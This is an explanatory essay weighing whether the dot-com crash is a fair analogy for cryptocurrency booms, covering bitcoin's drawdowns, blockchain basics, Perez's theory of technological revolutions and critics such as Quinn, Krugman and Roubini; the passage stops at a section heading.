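# Is the dot-com crash a fair analogy for the cryptocurrency boom?

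## The two booms and their crashes

The dot-com bubble was a steep rise in the share prices of internet companies in the late 1990s, followed by a collapse between March 2000 and October 2002. Cryptocurrencies are digital units that people trade and sometimes use as money. Bitcoin, the oldest and best known, dates from 2009, and its price has boomed and crashed several times since. Commentators have compared crypto to the dot-com bubble since at least 2014. Some offer the comparison as reassurance, because the internet went on to carry much of the world's commerce after the crash and they expect crypto to do the same. Others use it as a warning, or think it is too favorable to crypto.

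A bubble is a period in which an asset's price rises far above its fundamental value and then falls back. Fundamental value is what the asset is worth from the income or use it will provide, apart from the hope of selling it to someone else for more. Fundamental value has to be argued for rather than looked up, so a price chart alone can't show whether something was a bubble, though an 80% fall strongly suggests it was.

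### The dot-com boom

The World Wide Web dates from 1991, and Mosaic, a browser that ordinary people could use, came out in 1993. By 1995 more than 40 million people were online. Amazon and eBay both opened that year. Companies like these sold shares to raise money for growth long before they had profits.

A share is part ownership of a company. Its holder has a legal claim to part of any profit the company pays out, usually a vote, and a claim to part of anything left over if the company closes and has repaid its lenders. An internet share was a share in a company that did most of its business over the web.

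Most of these companies sold their shares on Nasdaq, an American stock exchange whose Composite index tracks the shares that trade there. The index rose from about 750 at the start of 1995 to a close of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, nearly seven times its earlier level. In 1999 it rose 85.6%, and shares in Qualcomm, a maker of mobile-phone technology, rose 2,619%. Late that year the index traded at more than 200 times annual earnings. Many of the newest companies had no earnings. Amazon, for example, was worth over $14 billion in 1998 and had yet to make a profit.

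Several events helped end the boom. The US Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates. On 20 March 2000 the financial weekly *Barron's* ran a cover story warning that internet companies were running out of cash. The same day the software company MicroStrategy announced that it would restate its revenue, and its shares fell 62%. In the week ending 14 April the Nasdaq fell 25%. The pet-supplies retailer Pets.com shut in November, nine months after going public. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom pushed prices lower still, and on 9 October 2002 the Nasdaq closed at 1,114.11, down 78% from its peak. By then shares had lost about $5 trillion in value.

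The Nasdaq did not close above its March 2000 peak until 23 April 2015. US consumer prices had risen by more than a third by then, so the index took even longer to recover its value in real terms.

### The arithmetic of a fall

A drawdown is the percentage fall from a price peak to the lowest point that follows it. Recovering from a drawdown takes a larger percentage gain than the fall itself. Someone who starts with $100 and suffers an 80% drawdown has $20 left, which must grow fivefold to become $100 again. In general, if the price falls by a fraction *d*, it must then reach 1/(1 − *d*) times its low to get back to the peak, so a 50% fall needs a doubling and a 90% fall needs a tenfold rise. A 90% fall is therefore much worse than an 80% fall, because it leaves the holder with half as much.

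The Nasdaq had to rise to about 4.5 times its low to regain its peak. This took twelve and a half years, at roughly 13% a year. That is fast growth for a stock market, but people who bought at the top still had to wait until 2015 to break even.

### What a coin is and how a blockchain records a payment

A programmer or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched Bitcoin in January 2009. A coin exists only as entries in a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and no single owner controls.

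Suppose Ana wants to pay Ben a hundredth of a bitcoin, about $460 at the price of early December 2026. Her wallet program holds a private key, a number that only she should know. The program writes a short message reassigning that amount, from coins she received earlier, to Ben's address, and signs the message with the key. Anyone can use the signature to check that the holder of the key approved the payment, but nobody should be able to work out the key from it. People questioned this kind of protection during the encryption scare of December 2026. The message then spreads across the network, where other computers check the signature and make sure that Ana has not already spent the same coins.

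Miners are computers that compete for the right to add entries to the record. Each miner gathers waiting payments into a batch called a block and searches for a number that, when scrambled together with the block's contents, gives a result below a set threshold. Miners can find this number only by guessing an enormous number of times, which uses electricity, so the method is called proof of work. About every ten minutes, a miner succeeds, adds its block to the record, and collects newly created coins and the payers' fees. Each block also contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who wanted to erase Ana's payment would have to redo the work for that block and every later one while the rest of the network kept adding more.

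In *Persistent structural regimes in Bitcoin transactions relate to market cycles*, Araujo dos Santos, Di Antonio and Javarone (2026) explain that the blockchain holds every transaction made on it but not the dollar price, which buyers and sellers set on outside markets. They also point out that the blockchain doesn't record the reason for a transaction, so a trade, a payment for goods and an owner moving coins between two of their own addresses can all look the same.

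Ben's hundredth of a bitcoin gives him no claim on anybody, because there is no company behind it and no profit to share. Most other tokens, the units created on bitcoin's rivals and successors, also carry no legal claim on a company's profits. But in the initial coin offerings of 2017 and 2018, which sold new tokens to the public to fund projects, many buyers treated them much like shares in a start-up. A stablecoin is a different kind of token, meant to stay at a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and its issuer usually holds reserves to back it.

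### Five crashes in fifteen years

In February 2011 one bitcoin cost about a dollar. By June it cost $29.58, partly because of press attention to Silk Road, an online drug market that took payment in bitcoin. By November it cost $2.14. Bitcoin has boomed and crashed four more times since, at much higher prices.

| | Peak | Low | Drawdown | Rise needed from the low | Time from peak to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
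| Bitcoin, 2011 | $29.58 (June 2011) | $2.14 (November 2011) | 93% | 13.8 times | about 20 months (February 2013) |
| Bitcoin, 2013–15 | $1,127 (November 2013) | $172 (January 2015) | 85% | 6.5 times | about 39 months (February 2017) |
| Bitcoin, 2017–18 | $19,641 (December 2017) | $3,185 (December 2018) | 84% | 6.2 times | about 36 months (late 2020) |
| Bitcoin, 2021–22 | $67,542 (November 2021) | $15,758 (November 2022) | 77% | 4.3 times | about 28 months (March 2024) |
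| Bitcoin, since 2025 | $126,296 (October 2025) | $40,907 so far (5 December 2026) | 68% so far | 3.1 times | not recovered |
| Nasdaq Composite | 5,048.62 (March 2000) | 1,114.11 (October 2002) | 78% | 4.5 times | 181 months (April 2015) |

The rows for 2017 and 2021 use daily closing prices from *Bitcoin Runs on a Clock* (2026), a study of the timing of bitcoin's peaks and lows. The two oldest rows are less precise, since exchanges in those years could quote quite different prices for the same coin. The row for the fall since 2025 compares the highest price on the Coinbase exchange with the low in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74* (2026). The lowest price in the data firm CoinGecko's series was $43,303, which would make the fall 66%.

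Bitcoin's falls have been about as deep as the Nasdaq's, but it has so far recovered far more quickly. Each fall has been shallower than the one before, though the rises have shrunk too. *Regularity in Cryptocurrency Market Cycles* (Zatwarnicki, Stolarski and Lewoniewski, 2026) measures each boom from the last "halving", when bitcoin's software cuts miners' reward of new coins in half, which happens about every four years. After the 2012 halving, bitcoin's price rose to 100 times its halving-day level. The next three booms reached 30, 7.9 and 1.9 times their halving-day levels. Smaller rises leave smaller gains to lose, so the shallower falls are only weak evidence that bitcoin has become safer to own.

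They also found that the last three peaks in the value of the whole crypto market came 547, 546 and 534 days after a halving. Zatwarnicki and colleagues don't regard this as a law, as many traders do, because the pattern rests on two finished cycles and one unfinished one, and the peak of December 2013 came much earlier, about a year after its halving. The current decline has already lasted longer than those that began in 2013, 2017 and 2021, which Araujo dos Santos and colleagues put at 52 to 58 weeks from peak to low. It was in its 61st week on 5 December 2026, when bitcoin touched its lowest price of the decline so far.

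That decline came in stages. Bitcoin dropped 35% in the six weeks after its October 2025 record, to $82,000 (Fortune, 2025). It touched about $60,000 in February 2026 and slipped a little below that at the start of July, then climbed back above $87,000 in September. A $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October set off another fall, and on the morning of 2 December the price was still $59,818 (Hostetler, 2026, *Current price of Bitcoin for Dec. 2, 2026*). Fears then spread that AI had weakened the encryption that crypto depends on. On the evening of Friday 4 December the price fell about 10% in half an hour, and by Saturday it was below $42,000, its lowest since January 2024 (Cabral, 2026, *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*).

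Borrowed money made the drop steeper. When the price falls far enough, traders who borrowed to buy have to sell to cover their loans, which lowers the price further and forces others to sell. *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026) cites CoinGecko's count of more than 500,000 traders forced to sell this way. Futures on the shares of Strategy, one of the largest holders of bitcoin, were down 17% that Saturday morning. Strategy is the software company formerly called MicroStrategy, whose shares lost 62% in a day in March 2000.

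Bitcoin had recovered to about $46,000 by the evening of 6 December 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Bitcoin erholt sich etwas* (2026), a German wire report. That was 64% below its record and about a third below its November 2021 peak. Someone who bought at the 2021 peak and held on was therefore losing money five years later, despite having been well ahead in between.

The total value of all cryptocurrencies followed a similar course. It peaked at about $3 trillion in November 2021 and, on Berkowitz's figures, at about $4.4 trillion in October 2025. On the morning of 5 December 2026 it was $1.718 trillion, about 61% below the 2025 peak, after falling $203 billion in the previous 24 hours. These totals are a poorer measure of investors' returns than an index, because they grow whenever somebody issues new tokens or stablecoins, even if existing holdings have not risen in value.

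### What "fair analogy" could mean

People who call the comparison fair, or unfair, are often talking about different things.

People who draw the analogy may mean the price path. The crashes were similar in depth, with the Nasdaq falling 78% and bitcoin falling 77% to 93% in its four completed crashes. The timing matches poorly. The Nasdaq collapsed once, over 31 months, and took 15 years to regain its peak, while bitcoin has crashed every few years and, until now, has set a new record within 39 months of each peak. The two are also hard to compare because the Nasdaq Composite covers thousands of companies, good and bad, while bitcoin is a single coin, the most successful of them all. A closer match for bitcoin would be Amazon, whose shares fell by more than 90% and did not regain their 1999 high until 2009. But choosing Amazon and bitcoin means choosing two winners after the fact, which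 is survivorship bias, the error of judging a class by the members that lasted and overlooking those that disappeared.

They may instead be comparing financial behaviour, meaning that in both booms people bought because prices were rising and borrowed to do it, while promoters sold them whatever carried the fashionable label. This comparison also includes fraud, such as at WorldCom and at the crypto exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. The claim needs evidence about buyers and sellers, and it could hold in full whether or not the underlying technology was any good.

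People who compare crypto to the dot-com boom may also mean that the technology will eventually succeed, as the internet did. This claim matters most to those who find the analogy comforting, but it is the one for which price history provides the least evidence. Crypto's four price recoveries show that new buyers arrived each time, not that anyone had found a use for a blockchain that a bank or an ordinary database could not serve as well. Even if the technology succeeds, people who hold coins might not profit. An investor who was right about the web and put everything into the Nasdaq in March 2000 could have lost 78% by October 2002.

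## The case that crypto is repeating the dot-com pattern

Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote the Mosaic browser and co-founded the browser company Netscape, made the best-known version of the optimists' case. *Why Bitcoin Matters* (Andreessen, 2014) compared bitcoin with personal computers in 1975 and the internet in 1993. In each case, he wrote, technologists spent their nights and weekends on something the establishment scorned, and people later wondered why its promise had not been obvious. The New York Times published the essay in January 2014, with a note that his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had put just under $50 million into bitcoin start-ups.

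Andreessen claimed that bitcoin solved the old computer science problem of how strangers can agree on one record when some of them may be cheating. People could then send property over the internet without a bank. He expected shops to take bitcoin to avoid card fees of 2% to 3%, migrants to use it for the more than $400 billion a year they sent home, and readers to use it to pay tiny sums for single news articles.

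Few people used bitcoin for any of this in 2014. Andreessen replied that critics had said the same about personal computers and the internet at a similar stage. He was right, but the argument is weak because critics have also said it about inventions that went nowhere. CoinDesk's *Marc Andreessen Explains Why 2014 Will be the Year of Bitcoin* included the objection that such analogies "tend to work both ways".

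He also argued that speculation was useful. A currency has to be worth something before people can use it for payments. If all the bitcoins in existence are worth $1 million, nobody can use them to send $10 million. Speculators who push the price up therefore make the network useful sooner, which is why optimists can see a bubble as helping the technology. But people who expect a coin's price to rise have a good reason not to spend it.

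Two months later Andreessen changed the comparison to the internet of 1994, according to CoinDesk's *Andreessen at CoinSummit*. Chris Dixon, another partner at his firm, likened bitcoins to early internet domain names. In January 2021 Mark Cuban, who had sold the streaming site Broadcast.com to Yahoo near the top of the dot-com boom, wrote on Twitter that crypto trading was exactly like the internet-stock bubble. He predicted that bitcoin, ether and a few others would survive and thrive as Amazon and eBay had, but that many would not.

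Andreessen Horowitz has a large financial stake in this view. Its four crypto funds raised about $7.6 billion between 2018 and 2022, according to the crypto critic Molly White in *Narrative over numbers*.

### The steps of the argument

Put together, the optimists' case runs roughly like this:

1. A new general-purpose technology appears, and speculators buy whatever is connected with it.
2. Prices rise far ahead of actual use, then crash.
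3. The crash finishes off the weak projects.
4. The survivors keep building and eventually deliver what the boom promised, as Amazon did after its shares had lost more than 90%.

Hardly anyone disputes that crypto has followed the early steps of the dot-com pattern. People disagree about the last step, and the optimists' best support for it is that many dot-com failures were good ideas that came too soon. *Technological Trends, Financial Capital, and the Dynamics of Disruption* (Wilson and Dixon, 2018) gives some examples. Dixon remembered a board game called Dot Bomb that mocked the worst business ideas of the 1990s, such as grocery delivery. By 2018 nearly all of those ideas had become successful companies. Fred Wilson, a venture capitalist at Union Square Ventures and a longtime internet investor, knew an entrepreneur who had built something like YouTube in about 1999, before most homes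 had the broadband that online video needed.

Wilson thought crypto's equivalent of broadband would be a network that no one controls but that could still handle payments as fast as a system of cash machines. He expected few people beyond enthusiasts to use crypto applications until it existed. That claim is more useful than "it will be like the internet" because it identifies what is missing. Slow networks were a real obstacle, but faster ones only help if people want the applications they make possible, as people already wanted video before broadband.

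Dixon and his colleague Eddy Lazzarin (2020) also try to explain, in *The Crypto Price-Innovation Cycle*, why crypto keeps booming and crashing when the dot-com boom happened once. They argue that a price rise attracts attention, some of the newcomers write code and start companies, and their products set off the next boom. They counted start-ups, developer activity and social media comments over ten years and found that all three held up after prices fell. Start-ups and developers each grew roughly tenfold in the boom that peaked in 2013 and again in the one that peaked in 2017.

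The study's measure of developer activity is weaker than it sounds because it adds up "stars" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a star is more like a bookmark than a piece of work. Comments also measure interest, and the start-up figure counts companies that raised a first round of funding. The study is therefore good evidence that people and money kept coming into crypto, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone outside crypto used what they made.

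Dixon gave a rather different account in 2022, when bitcoin was down about 50% for the year. *Is crypto crumbling, or is it merely in the 'incubation phase'?* (Prater, 2022) reports his view that finance and products run on separate tracks. His example in a16z crypto's *Product cycles vs financial cycles* is the smartphone, which companies had been trying to build since 1990 but which took off only after the iPhone launched in 2007. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If rising prices attract builders, a long slump should slow the building, but if the tracks are mostly independent, a slump is no cause for alarm and a recovery is no evidence of progress.

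### Carlota Perez's theory of technological revolutions

The economist Carlota Perez gave the optimists a general theory in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, published in 2002, during the slump that followed the dot-com crash. Perez counts five technological revolutions, which she dates from Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771, the Rocket steam locomotive in 1829, Carnegie's steel plant in 1875, the Ford Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. Each passes through the same stages over about 50 to 60 years.

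The first half is the installation period. It opens with irruption, when the technology is "a small fact and a big promise", in a phrase of Perez's that the business newsletter Stratechery quotes. Then comes the frenzy, when speculators look for ever larger gains. Perez thinks the frenzy is useful because it funds networks that investors who want steady profits will not pay for. A railway or a telephone network loses money until it reaches enough places, but speculators will still fund it because they only expect to sell their shares for more.

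The frenzy ends because share prices no longer reflect what companies earn, and because so much of the new wealth has gone to a few people that too few customers can afford the products. A crash and a recession follow, and governments write new rules. Perez calls this the turning point. The deployment period comes next. It begins with a "golden age" in which the technology spreads through the whole economy, and ends with a slow maturity in which markets become saturated and investors look for the next revolution.

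Perez holds that every golden age has depended on political choices. The one after the mass-production revolution took a world war, the welfare state and policies that encouraged people to buy suburban houses and the goods to fill them. Investors who borrow the theory tend to leave this part out, although it means that a crash does not automatically lead to success.

### Crypto's place in the theory

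Fred Wilson applied Carlota Perez's theory to bitcoin in February 2015, a month after its price had touched $172. In *The Carlota Perez Framework*, a post on his blog AVC, he wrote that if bitcoin was going to be a meaningful revolution, a major financial break would come at some point. He thought a collapse in bitcoin's price was very likely, trouble across crypto companies was also likely, and a wider market crash was less likely. One reader replied that Perez had studied only technologies that succeeded, which is survivorship bias.

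By 2018 Wilson was writing on his blog, AVC, that Satoshi Nakamoto's original bitcoin paper was the "big bang" of a new cycle. He called the ICO boom, which had raised over $20 billion in 18 months, the cycle's frenzy stage. The next stage, deployment, still needed faster networks that used less energy, better tools for programmers and hundreds of millions of people with crypto wallets. Wilson expected most of the thousands of projects to fail and the survivors to include the next Google and Amazon.

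In a 2019 Twitter post that Stratechery reproduces, Perez listed blockchains with AI, robots and 3D technology as parts of the computing revolution that began in 1971. She thinks that revolution has had two frenzies and no golden age yet, and that the present resembles the 1930s. *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) mentions cryptocurrencies only in passing, as one of many things that people have called a revolution. The piece is about AI, but it defines technological revolutions generally, as clusters of connected innovations, usually with a cheap input that every industry uses and a new infrastructure. A single technology is not enough. Plastics, for example, transformed industry after industry in the middle of the mass-production age but don't count as a revolution of their own.

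If Perez is right, crypto could still become very useful, as plastics did. But its crashes would not mark a turning point, and her theory would give no reason to expect a golden age of crypto after them.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, disagreed with her in October 2021, though he said he was unsure. He argued that a few companies came to dominate the computing age, whereas crypto's selling point is that nobody is in charge, which made it the most obvious candidate for a new revolution. He also noted that 30 years separated Intel's microprocessor from the dot-com crash. Bitcoin's founding paper dates from 2008, so the same interval would put crypto's great crash at about 2038, and every crash so far would be a minor one. *AI + Crypto*, by Grossman, a partner at Wilson's own firm, instead places the present late in the age that began in 1971. People who accept the theory have placed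 crypto both at the start of one revolution and near the end of another, so the theory can't be much of a guide to what happens next.

### O'Reilly's objection

Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher who defined the term Web 2.0, used Perez against optimists about web3, the name for a web whose services would run on blockchains. *Why it's too early to get excited about Web3* (O'Reilly, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of bubble. The Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s left no new infrastructure behind, whereas the canal, railway and dot-com bubbles lost investors their money but left canals, railways and fiber-optic cables. On Perez's account, then, people can recognize a real revolution during its bubble by looking at what investors are paying to build.

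O'Reilly could see little crypto money going into productive investment in the ordinary economy, and he asked readers to send him examples. He contrasted crypto with Tesla, whose wildly high share price had helped pay for a national network of car chargers. He also complained that crypto had no working connection to the law. In 2021 a group called ConstitutionDAO pooled crypto to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution. Its members would have had no legal stake in the document if the group had won, and when it lost, the organizers had trouble returning the money.

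He also criticized the idea that a few winners would emerge. He wrote that the dot-com survivors were making a lot of money, had millions of daily users and had needed little funding. Yahoo, Google and Amazon raised about $151 million between them. The ICO boom raised more than 130 times as much, though across thousands of projects. He added that Apple and Microsoft, already old companies, did as well in the next era as the newcomers.

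An optimist can answer that crypto's infrastructure is software. Thompson, for example, thought the thing to watch was how many people had installed wallets by the time the bubble burst. But a wallet is useful only to someone who wants to use a blockchain, while a spare fiber cable can carry any kind of data, including for uses nobody had thought of when it was laid.

O'Reilly pointed out that smartphones and online maps came after the dot-com crash, and he suspected that most of crypto was also yet to come.

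### "Still early"

Some argue that few people use crypto because it is at an early stage, and that more will use it later. a16z crypto's *Introducing the 2022 State of Crypto Report* (2022) estimated that between 7 million and 50 million people were using Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. It judged that crypto was therefore about where the internet was in 1995, and that it might reach a billion users by 2031, since the internet had done so in 2005.

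Getting there in nine years would take growth of about 40% a year from 50 million, or about 74% a year from 7 million. The comparison with 1995 also fits only the top of that range, because more than 40 million people were online that year. In January 2014, Andreessen had made the comparison with 1993, and eight years later his firm had moved it only to 1995. Eight years after 1993, the web had Amazon, eBay and Google, and the dot-com boom had ended. But Andreessen was talking about bitcoin, and the later report was about web3, which was newer.

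O'Reilly also thought crypto was early. He told CBS News that web3 was at "about 1983", before the web existed, and that people should get ready for a crash. He saw high prices for such an early technology as a reason to stay away.

Dixon still holds the optimistic view. In a conversation a16z published in February 2025, he argued that technology waves arrive in twos and threes, as mobile phones, social media and cloud computing did, and grouped crypto with AI and new kinds of device. His 2024 book, *Read Write Own*, argued that users would soon own parts of the web (Albergotti, 2024, *Andreessen Horowitz’s crypto boss isn’t backing down*). By 2026 that seemed distant. Roberts (2026), in *Crypto is entering its ‘collared-shirt’ era says Andreessen Horowitz partner Guy Wuollet*, recalls that the firm had predicted mass consumer adoption only two years earlier.

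In February 2026, with bitcoin far below its record, Dixon disputed the claim that crypto's uses outside finance were dead in a16z crypto's *The long game for crypto*. The internet began with basic connections between computers, he wrote, and social media came only once hundreds of millions of people were online. Crypto may likewise need hundreds of millions of people using it for payments and savings before games or media work. He conceded that years of scams had damaged trust in tokens. His best evidence was stablecoins, which spread faster than he had expected after the GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, gave them clear rules.

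This is a reasonable account of how networks grow, and stablecoins are a real success, though a token that stands for a dollar is very different from the currency Andreessen described in 2014. But it is hard to know when to give up on this account. Dixon notes that AI took off some 80 years after the first paper on neural networks, in 1943, and a wait that long could excuse almost any disappointment. His firm's funds have a shorter horizon, of ten years or more. Its first crypto fund dates from 2018, so from 2028 onward that fund's investors might reasonably ask whether to give up.

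### Recovery from every earlier crash

Many holders rely on a simpler argument, that bitcoin has always recovered. In February 2014, a month after Andreessen's essay, the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed. It had handled over 70% of bitcoin trading a few months earlier, according to Blockworks' *Where is Satoshi's Nobel Prize?*. Bitcoin's price kept falling for almost a year. Yet someone who bought at the November 2013 peak and never sold would have had about 40 times their money on 6 December 2026, even after the latest crash.

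Investors were using this record as a guide only weeks before that crash got worse. On 17 November 2026, with bitcoin about 49% below its high, *Bitcoin's 5-Year Outlook* (Daodu, 2026) used its earlier 50% falls to gauge the next five years. Three days earlier, EconoTimes' *Bitcoin's 53% Cycle Loss Was Smaller Than Earlier Drawdowns* (2026) reported that Samir Kerbage, chief investment officer of the crypto fund manager Hashdex, thought the low might already have passed, though he allowed for another decline. Bitcoin fell much further in early December.

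When bitcoin reached a record price in October 2025, it had recovered from all four of its earlier crashes, a better record than most speculative assets have. That counts in its favor, but less than it seems to, because any asset at a record price has by definition recovered from all its earlier crashes. The Nasdaq had done so too when it peaked on 10 March 2000, just before the dot-com crash.

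## The case that the comparison flatters crypto

The optimists' case depends on blockchains being useful in the way the web was. William Quinn, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast who wrote a 2020 history of bubbles with John Turner, thinks they are not. *Which historical bubble is most like the crypto bubble?* (Quinn, 2023), a guest post on the crypto critic David Gerard's blog, compares crypto with the famous bubbles to look for a match.

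Quinn could see why people compared crypto to the dot-com boom. In both cases an exciting technology reached the public while interest rates were low, early buyers quickly became rich, and investors poured money into whatever came next. But he called it a "very flattering comparison". The internet was still valuable after the crash, and companies from the boom went on to change the world, whereas he thought crypto and blockchains were "simply not very useful".

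Quinn didn't argue that last point himself, but referred readers to Gerard's blog and books. Quinn's expertise is in how bubbles work, so his verdict on the technology is only as strong as other sceptics' arguments.

His own argument is about bitcoin as an investment. Every earlier bubble he had come across involved a commodity, a collectible or an asset that produced income. Bitcoin is useful only if other people will accept it, and nobody claims it will ever produce income. It also costs money to run, because miners must pay for machines and electricity in ordinary currency.

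If he had to pick a precedent, Quinn would pick the Mississippi Bubble of 1718–20, in which the financier John Law turned French government debt into shares in a trading company and introduced paper banknotes. Quinn thought crypto exchanges had similarly engineered a boom in 2021 by running the markets, lending to traders and using stablecoins as a new kind of money. But Law's company controlled an enormous share of French commerce, and its collapse did serious economic damage. Crypto had so few ties to the rest of the economy that Quinn thought it almost inconceivable that its crash would cause a financial crisis.

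### Three separate claims

Nouriel Roubini, an economist known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, made a blunter case to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 October 2018, when bitcoin had lost about two-thirds of its value since January. He called crypto the "mother and father of all scams" and bubbles, Bitcoin Magazine (2018) reported. He also said that blockchain was overhyped, that bitcoin could not scale to many users and was not really decentralized, and that only criminals and terrorists used it. Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, also saw few real-world uses, according to *Senate Banking Committee Hearing on Cryptocurrencies and Blockchain*, a summary by the securities industry group SIFMA.

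Attacks like this combine three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Blockchains solve no problem that an ordinary database doesn't solve better.
- People mainly use crypto to speculate or to commit crimes.
- Holders can profit only from people who buy after them.

The claim about databases matters most to the dot-com comparison, because a technology that does nothing better than its rivals will not succeed as the web did. The claim about later buyers matters more to investors, and it could be true even if blockchains proved very useful.

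### Whether a database would do better

On 1 June 2022, 26 computer scientists, software engineers and other technologists sent congressional leaders a *Letter in Support of Responsible Fintech Policy* (Bayat, Bray, Booch and colleagues, 2022). The 26 included the security expert Bruce Schneier and Jamie Zawinski, a former developer at Netscape, Andreessen's old company. About 1,700 people had signed by the time the organizers closed the list, according to Stephen Diehl, one of the organizers, in *Congressional Letter Campaign*.

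The signers wrote that since 1980 people had used ledgers that can be added to but not altered, though for rather limited purposes. They thought this design was a defect for ordinary finance. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment because its staff can change the record, a power that blockchain's designers set out to remove. A public ledger also exposes its users' finances, while the few systems that hide them are useful to money launderers. The signers called blockchain "a solution in search of a problem" and denied that its troubles were the growing pains of a young technology.

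The claim that blockchain transactions can't be reversed is overstated, because they can be if enough people agree. In 2016 most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that returned the coins a hacker had taken from an investment fund called The DAO. The companies behind the largest stablecoins can also freeze tokens. But both remedies depend on a group taking charge, which blockchains were meant to make unnecessary.

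The Block's *Open letter to Congress highlights rift among technologists over blockchains* describes a reply to Congress from twenty human rights activists, who argued that crypto helps people resist "monetary colonialism". Their objection shows that the database claim depends on having somebody trustworthy to run the database. An American with an insured bank account has that, but a dissident whose government can freeze bank accounts may not. The original letter's argument is therefore much stronger for the "ordinary Americans" its signers had in mind than for everyone.

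### Speculation and crime

In May 2022, just after the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed, the Nobel laureate economist Paul Krugman wrote that people used cryptocurrencies for almost nothing except speculating in crypto. TerraUSD had been backed only by another token, Luna, which lost 97% of its value in a day. Krugman (2022) had heard many people ask crypto's supporters what it could do that debit cards or the payment app Venmo didn't do more easily and cheaply. Apart from illegal transactions, he had yet to hear a coherent answer. El Salvador had made bitcoin legal tender and subsidized its use, and he judged the experiment a failure.

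Krugman's exception for illegal transactions weakens the claim about databases. If criminals choose crypto because no bank can block the payment, it solves a problem for them that a bank's database doesn't. It may also solve that problem for other people whom banks refuse to serve. Sceptics can reasonably say this use does more harm than good, but then they can't also say the technology does nothing new.

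Speculation and crime are also different accusations. Taken literally, Roubini's remark that only criminals and terrorists used bitcoin contradicts his view that it was a bubble, since a bubble needs speculators. Krugman blamed speculation in 2022. By February 2026, in *Is This Crypto's Fimbulwinter?*, he accepted that people used stablecoins for some payments but thought their main use appeared to be criminal.

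Supporters have often blamed hostile regulators for crypto's lack of everyday uses. That explanation became harder to defend after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 and loosened the rules. *Crypto Is Pointless. Not Even the White House Can Fix That*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that crypto has still made little progress in joining the real economy. Stablecoins are the main exception. Even Roubini called them crypto's one "killer app" in a February 2026 column, published by interest.co.nz as *Nouriel Roubini thinks the writing is on the wall*, but he added that they were only a digital version of ordinary money, which banks had digitized decades ago.

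### Where holders' profits come from

Because bitcoin has no profits to share, any money that holders take out has to come from somebody buying in.

Suppose buyers spend $1,000 on bitcoin over some period, and $50 of it goes to miners, who sell new coins to cover their electricity bills. The other $950 goes to holders who sell. As a group, investors have put in $50 more than they have taken out, whatever happened to the price. They still own coins, but they need more buyers to turn those coins into cash. Quinn calls this a negative-sum investment.

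The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't predict when the buyers will run out. Krugman pointed out in May 2022 that crypto had kept rising by attracting a wider and wider range of investors. Matt Damon and Kim Kardashian had already endorsed it, and he found it hard to see who was left to recruit. Bitcoin passed its old peak less than two years later. In 2026 he named some of the new buyers, companies such as Strategy that sell shares and bonds to buy coins.

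Gold is a counterexample. It pays no income either, and its price depends heavily on people expecting others to want it, although jewelers and manufacturers would still buy some. Krugman concedes that bitcoin's value could make sense if it took over even part of gold's role as a refuge in dangerous times, but he and Roubini both think it has failed as a refuge. Gold rose more than 60% in 2025, a year of trade wars and worries about the dollar. Roubini noted that bitcoin fell 6% that year. One year can't settle the matter, but a refuge should have done well in those conditions.

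### Ponzi schemes, subprime loans and private banknotes

The sceptics have proposed several comparisons they think fit better. The most common is the Ponzi scheme, in which a promoter pays early investors with later investors' money and passes it off as profit. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, told a House committee in September 2022 that cryptocurrencies were "decentralized Ponzi schemes", as Daniel (2023) recalls in *‘A fraud and a bubble are two different things’*.

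Quinn was more careful about calling bitcoin a fraud, because a fraud needs a perpetrator and he thought bitcoin was a sincere political project that now runs without its creator. He borrowed the writer J.P. Koning's idea that bitcoin improves on the Ponzi scheme, since nobody can run off with all the money and the authorities can't simply shut it down. In practice most people use exchanges, which can be looted or shut down. Quinn concluded that crypto was either a stupider bubble than any before it or a smarter Ponzi, and probably something in between. The Ponzi comparison explains why holders need new buyers, but it doesn't account for the fact that bitcoin's holders can see where their gains come from, or that bitcoin has survived four crashes that would have ended an ordinary Ponzi scheme.

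Krugman preferred to compare crypto to subprime lending, the sale of risky mortgages to Americans with poor credit before 2008. He made the comparison in a January 2022 New York Times column, which the Star Tribune reprinted as *How crypto echoes subprime* (2022). He cited a survey by the research organization NORC, which found that 44% of crypto investors were not white and 55% had no college degree. NORC welcomed this as opening up investment to more people, and Krugman remembered people praising subprime loans in the same way. He didn't expect a second financial crisis, because the $1.3 trillion that crypto had lost by then was only about 6% of US annual output. The comparison explains who gets hurt when crypto falls, but unlike crypto, subprime mortgages paid for real houses and their losses spread through the banks.

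Roubini compares stablecoins to the private banknotes of nineteenth-century America. For several decades before the Civil War, many states let almost anyone who met set conditions open a bank and issue notes, which the bank promised to exchange for gold or silver coin. Some banks issued more notes than they could redeem, and noteholders lost money. Roubini thinks the GENIUS Act, the 2025 stablecoin law, risks a repeat because issuers have neither deposit insurance nor a central bank to lend to them in a panic. A few issuers could start a run by investing badly or keeping their reserves in a weak bank.

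Something like this happened in March 2023, when the stablecoin USDC fell below 90 cents because its issuer, Circle, had $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC recovered after the US government guaranteed the deposits. The banknote comparison explains why a stablecoin can suffer a run, but it leaves out the new law, which restricts reserves to cash, short-term government debt and similar assets. It also doesn't apply to bitcoin, which nobody has promised to redeem for anything.

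### "People said that about the internet"

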